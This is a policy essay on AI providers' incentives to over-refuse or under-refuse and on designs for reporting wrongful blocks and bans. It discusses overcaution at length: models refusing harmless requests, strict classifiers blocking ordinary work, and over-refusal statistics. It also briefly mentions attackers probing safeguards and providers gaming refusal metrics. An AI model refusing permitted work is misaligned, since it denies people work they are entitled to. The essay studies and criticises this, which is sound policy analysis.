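Critics of strict safeguards sometimes argue that liability pushes providers to block too much, because a provider may pay heavily for a harmful answer and almost nothing for a wrongful refusal. Suppose a request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to harm for which the provider would pay $5 million, so answering it has an expected cost of $5. Suppose also that refusing costs the user $20 in lost work but costs the provider only 50 cents, mostly from the small chance that the user leaves. The provider saves money by refusing, even though the answer is worth more than the risk.

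By the same reasoning, a provider can also block too little. Suppose answering a question would cause $40 of expected harm to other people, but victims can rarely prove the cause, so the provider expects to pay for only 1% of that harm. Its expected cost is then 40 cents, so it answers a question it should have refused. Whether providers block too much or too little depends on what share of the harm from answering and from refusing they pay for, and nobody has good figures for either share.

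Some evidence supports the critics' view. Families have sued over harmful answers, California has sued OpenAI over allegedly inadequate safeguards, and the EU can fine companies whose safeguards against fake intimate images are too weak. There are no comparable cases or penalties for refusals. Copyright law offers a partial precedent, because American websites can avoid liability by promptly removing material when somebody complains. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found in 2016 that almost 30% of the complaints they examined were of questionable validity, but a website that ignores a bad complaint risks liability it could avoid by complying.

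It is less clear that liability explains the blocks described earlier. Anthropic said it made Fable 5's classifiers strict because of the danger of weapons and cyberattacks, and it might have set them the same way even if nobody could sue. The government order in June threatened its business more than any lawsuit over a single answer would.

Providers that wrongly withhold service can also lose customers. Hugging Face switched to another company's model, and Anthropic loosened its biology classifier within two months of restoring Fable 5, without any court or regulator requiring it. A failure can also cost a company a lot of money before any judgment. CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses related to its July 2024 failure over two financial years, after insurance, and separately offered its customers special packages.

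Competition works best for customers who notice a refusal, know it was a mistake and can switch providers. Hospitals and their patients often don't meet these conditions. The provider may also lose too little business to notice. If a classifier wrongly blocks all of one laboratory's requests and affects nobody else, the provider loses one customer, while loosening the classifier for everyone might expose the provider to a much larger claim. If every major provider faces the same lawsuits, their models may all refuse the same questions from the laboratory.

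## Should wrongful unavailability be reportable?

If courts and customers can't reliably make a provider pay for a wrongful block, a law could at least require the provider to report it. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York don't require this for most blocks, and people who want broader reporting have mostly focused on other harms. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* proposes a way for the British government to learn when an AI system has wrongly cut off somebody's benefits, but its examples don't include losing the AI service itself.

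### The case for a duty

Regulators currently hear mostly about AI systems that did something harmful. An official who sees only harmful answers will reasonably ask for stricter filters, because the reports don't show how often filters block harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 32 models in which those with better safety scores tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). A regulator who ranked those models by safety score alone would have rewarded a lot of over-refusal. This doesn't show that every safety improvement increases over-refusal, and some newer models rarely refuse harmless requests.

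Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" to describe how developers are usually the only ones who can see the early signs of an AI incident but have the least incentive to report them. The same is true of refusals. Anthropic's billing rules, for example, depend on false-positive rates that it doesn't publish.

Outsiders have to rely on much cruder signals. In late August 2026 Google updated its Gemini app, and users complained that it had started refusing harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86, according to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), while the release notes mentioned only improvements to the models. The AI Downside is a critical blog that relies on user complaints, and ratings can fall for other reasons.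 Google could presumably find out whether refusals had increased by counting the prompts its filter blocked before and after the update.

The third argument is that many services depend on a few models, so one mistake can affect many of them. On 20 July 2026, some users of GitHub, which hosts software code, got failed or interrupted responses because an outside provider's model was returning errors, according to GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026). That was apparently a technical fault, but a bad classifier update could disrupt services in the same way. A hospital can hire a backup supplier without realizing that both suppliers use the same model. A public authority that received reports from the model's provider would be better placed to notice this shared dependence, which is a good reason not to leave the problem entirely to customers.

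### Too many reports

Suppose a provider handles 50 million requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.04% of them. If it had to report each block, the authorities would receive 20,000 reports a day from one company.

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. They also warned against duplication. Twenty-two US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap.

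The best reply is that a provider could report quarterly totals, which wouldn't overwhelm anyone. But this concedes most of the objection, because it gives up on reporting ordinary blocks individually.

### Weaker safeguards

A more serious worry is that providers would loosen their safeguards to improve the published figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a looser classifier would prevent 10 million wrongful blocks a year, each of which wastes 10 cents' worth of somebody's time. That would save $1 million a year. If the change also raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 100,000, it would add $1 million a year in expected costs and cancel the saving. Nobody could measure such a small change in the odds of a disaster, though everybody could see the drop in wrongful blocks.

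Anthropic gave a similar reason for blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

One reply is to publish wrongly blocked requests together with harmful requests that the safeguards missed. But finding the missed requests by sampling is impractical. If one allowed request in a million is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Results from tests in which experts attack the safeguards would be a reasonable substitute, though real attackers may try things the testers didn't.

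Another reply is that a provider can reduce both errors by building a better classifier. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't publish a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more dangerous requests through. The AI Downside also describes a red-team report that claimed Gemini's filters blocked harmless writing and missed explicit images. If that's right, Google could have reduced both errors. But the report appeared on 9 August, more than two weeks before Google's update, so it can't be evidence about the new filter.

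A law could also avoid penalizing high error rates, much as the electricity standard PRC-004 penalizes owners for failing to review misoperations but not for having them. Providers would then face less pressure, but still some, because journalists and customers would compare their error rates. The objection therefore seems strong enough to narrow the proposal. For classifiers that guard against biological weapons or similar dangers, a provider could report its error rates confidentially to a regulator.

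### Switching, contracts and competition

Some users can switch to an alternative, as Hugging Face did. But many companies lack its hardware and staff, and a patient whose hospital uses a blocked tool can't switch.

Switching can also hide near misses, which are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm, according to one estimate cited by Wei and Heim. If many legitimate users moved to models with weaker safeguards, strict filters on hosted models would protect the public less than they seem to. The objection is still mostly right for somebody who wants help with a short story, but it is much weaker for urgent work and for AI built into other products.

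The argument that contracts and competition are enough has a similar weakness. Contracts exclude most losses, and liability can push a provider to block too little as well as too much. Competition probably helped persuade Anthropic to improve its biology classifier, but customers can't choose the provider with fewer mistaken blocks if nobody publishes how often they happen.

The figures they do have can be misleading. OpenAI's *Some users will see higher error rates on Codex* (2026) notes that the company's availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Fable 5 set a record of 53% on the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam while refusing 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A buyer who saw only the score would not know how often the model had refused.

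This is a good argument for publishing refusal rates. It doesn't show that a regulator needs to receive reports as well, because customers could use published rates on their own.

### Helping attackers

Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, defended the company's original, hidden safeguards on language-model development partly on security grounds. It wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed," whereas hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). If so, openness also has a downside for legitimate users, because a visible filter may need a wider safety margin.

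But an attacker gains very little from knowing that a provider wrongly blocked 0.04% of harmless requests last quarter. Attackers can already probe a visible filter by sending requests and seeing which get through. Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards", which suggests it considers probing a real problem. Its August announcement even listed subjects that Fable 5 still passed to a weaker model.

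The reply works for overall rates, but not for examples of wrongly blocked requests or monthly figures detailed enough to show when a particular filter had become looser. Those examples and figures should go only to a regulator.

Confidential reports would be especially useful for hidden safeguards, since users can't complain about those.

### Companies with no duty to serve

An AI provider could be required to report wrongful blocks without being required to stop making them. It might object that its refusals are its own business because it can generally choose its customers, but a reporting requirement wouldn't take that choice away. California, for example, collects data on stopped robotaxis without requiring the companies to carry everyone.

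The objection has more legal force in the United States, where the Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't require social media companies to report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. A count of mistaken blocks is more factual than those reports, but someone has to judge which blocks were mistaken, and a provider might challenge a reporting rule on that basis.

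### Designing a rule

Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions: the purpose of the reports, who sends and receives them, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens after a report. They suggest separate systems for learning and for punishment, and warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. They didn't study refusals or calculate whether incident reporting would be worth its cost for AI.

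In their stress test, Gomez and colleagues found that a well-written trigger isn't enough, because it depends on agreed definitions, and those depend on data that somebody holds. They also found that current rules wait for confirmed harm, judge each incident on its own, and use some legal terms that nobody can measure.

All three faults would cause problems for refusals. The researchers' own criteria might also miss a large loss of service. The researchers considered separate tests for how many people an incident affects and how long it lasts, but decided to treat both as parts of severity. A six-hour mistake with no proven harm would therefore be unlikely to trigger international action.

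The four designs below are adapted for comparison and are not published proposals for AI refusals. The first is based on telephone rules. The second combines the electricity industry's reviews with the monitoring that Gomez and colleagues recommend. The third resembles the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and the fourth extends the appeals that some companies already offer.

| Design | Unit counted | Who judges that a block was wrongful | How someone could game it |
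|---|---|---|---|
| Event reports above a threshold | User-minutes lost in one event | The provider, subject to a regulator's review | Split the event, count few users as affected, or call the blocks planned |
| Periodic error rates | Harmless requests blocked, as a share of all harmless requests | Independent reviewers who read a random sample | Give useless answers instead of refusals, or loosen the filter during the audit |
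| Reports for critical uses | Blocked requests that delayed work on a listed use | The deployer, then its regulator | Ban the listed uses in the terms of service |
| Appeals with published statistics | Appeals filed and decisions reversed | The provider's staff or an outside body | Hide the appeal form, or reject appeals automatically |

Event reports would work best for a bad update that suddenly blocks many people. They would also give the public more information than companies now volunteer. For example, OpenAI (2026) reported that its systems incorrectly rejected requests to its coding tool for about two and a quarter hours on the night of 2 June, but it described the people affected only as "some customers".

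The rule would need precise terms. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited vague rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed or were safety-related. One later issued a recall for the problem it had disputed. To stop providers from splitting one event into several, a regulator could group incidents with the same cause, as Gomez and colleagues do in their framework.

The rule would also have to cover restrictions on whole accounts, because a mistaken one can affect a user's later requests as well. OpenAI explained in *Cyber Safety* that it was sending some suspicious cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model and planned to replace most checks on accounts with checks on individual requests. On OpenAI's API, access to some models "may be temporarily limited while activity is reviewed", so how long a user loses access depends partly on how long the review takes.

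Periodic error rates suit scattered mistakes much better and don't take much work to produce. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen blocks and judge 800 to be mistaken, the true share is probably within 2.5 percentage points of 80%. At five minutes per block, the review would take about 83 hours. The reviewers would see private conversations, though, so they would need strict confidentiality rules.

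They would also need written criteria for what counts as harmless. Drug research can resemble work on poisons, and Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Most tests count a refusal as a mistake only if the request was safe, but *Blind Refusal* argues that a model can also be wrong to refuse when somebody wants help getting around an unjust or absurd rule. Reviewers with different moral views could therefore reach different error rates from the same sample.

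The definition of a refusal matters just as much. The grading instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) count a partial answer as a non-refusal, and usually an irrelevant or garbled one too. That may be fine for research, but a provider graded this way could improve its score by answering a small part of each question. Reviewers should therefore count both refusals and answers that a safeguard made much worse, including by switching to a weaker model.

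A test on a single day wouldn't be enough either. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that used academic questions, warns that its results are a snapshot because the classifier can change without any change to the model. Auditors could make gaming harder by waiting until the period ends and then sampling real traffic from all of it. The provider would have to keep enough of that traffic, possibly for longer than Anthropic's usual 30 days.

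Some periodic reporting already exists. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers its moderation of content on parts of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. The company notes that the EU's templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai, so a rule requiring reports on refusals would probably need its own template.

**Reports for critical uses** would focus on the people least able to switch to another service, such as hospital patients. The deployer would file them because it knows what harm the interruption caused. A government could start with its own services, following Shaffer Shane's recommendation that Britain first report incidents in the public sector's use of AI. Gomez and colleagues also want severity scores to reflect how vulnerable the affected people are, which would help distinguish cutting off a triage tool from cutting off a novelist.

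The main danger is that providers would forbid critical uses to avoid the paperwork, leaving hospitals with fewer tools. The list of critical uses could also omit something important, as a list based on the AI Act's high-risk uses would have missed Hugging Face's investigation.

Of the four designs, only **appeals** could restore service to the person who lost it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 10.6% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3.3%. The higher reversal rate might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both.

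The total number of mistaken bans is hard to estimate from the statistics. If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic might have made close to 42,000 mistakes. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it made about 1.2 million. The larger figure is probably too high, because many banned accounts presumably belong to spammers who wouldn't bother to appeal. Some bans have nothing to do with misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a possible reason. The company promises to reply to appeals as soon as it can but gives no deadline.

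An appeal channel can also give users little real recourse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people whose Facebook or Instagram accounts Meta deleted by mistake could often appeal only to another AI system. No AI Lockout, a campaign about account bans, wants every appeal to get a real review, a real reason and a way to recover the account. Those demands seem reasonable for a lost account, but few people would file an appeal over one refused question.

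### Counting a six-hour mistake

Suppose a service has 5 million users, and a faulty filter blocks 2% of their requests for six hours. Each user sends ten requests during that time, all of them harmless, so the filter blocks 1 million of 50 million. The number of user-minutes depends on who counts as affected, and on whether the blocks are scattered or all fall on the same 100,000 people:

| Who counts as affected, and for how long | Blocks scattered at random | All blocks fall on 100,000 users |
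|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone the filter covers, for six hours | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Anyone with at least one block, for six hours | About 329 million | 36 million |
| Anyone with at least half their requests blocked, for six hours | Under 1,500 | 36 million |
| Anyone blocked, for one minute per block | 1 million | 1 million |

The FCC's reporting threshold for telephone outages is 900,000 user-minutes. If a user counts as affected after one block, the scattered mistake is about 366 times the threshold. If a user counts only after losing half of their requests, about four people out of 5 million qualify, and the provider has almost nothing to report.

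Counting everyone who has at least one request blocked also ranks the two mistakes wrongly. When the blocks are scattered, about 915,000 people lose at least one request, and most lose exactly one. When the blocks are concentrated, 100,000 people lose the service completely for six hours. That is surely worse, but the count is only about a ninth as large. The EU's rules for banks, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a good example of measurable thresholds, include a limit with the same flaw, set at more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000 clients. The scattered mistake would exceed that limit, and the concentrated one would fall just short.

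A periodic error rate counts requests, so a provider can report it without determining who was affected. In both cases the filter wrongly blocked 2% of harmless requests for six hours. If the normal rate is 0.05% and traffic is steady, the rate for a 30-day month rises to about 0.066%. Because that increase looks small, the provider should also publish the rate for its worst day, which would be about 0.54%, nearly 11 times normal.

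A serious limitation of the rate is that it's the same whether a million requests fail at random or 100,000 people lose service completely. Providers could address this by also publishing the share of customers who lost more than, say, half of their harmless requests. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but the provider would have to publish its overall error rate regardless.
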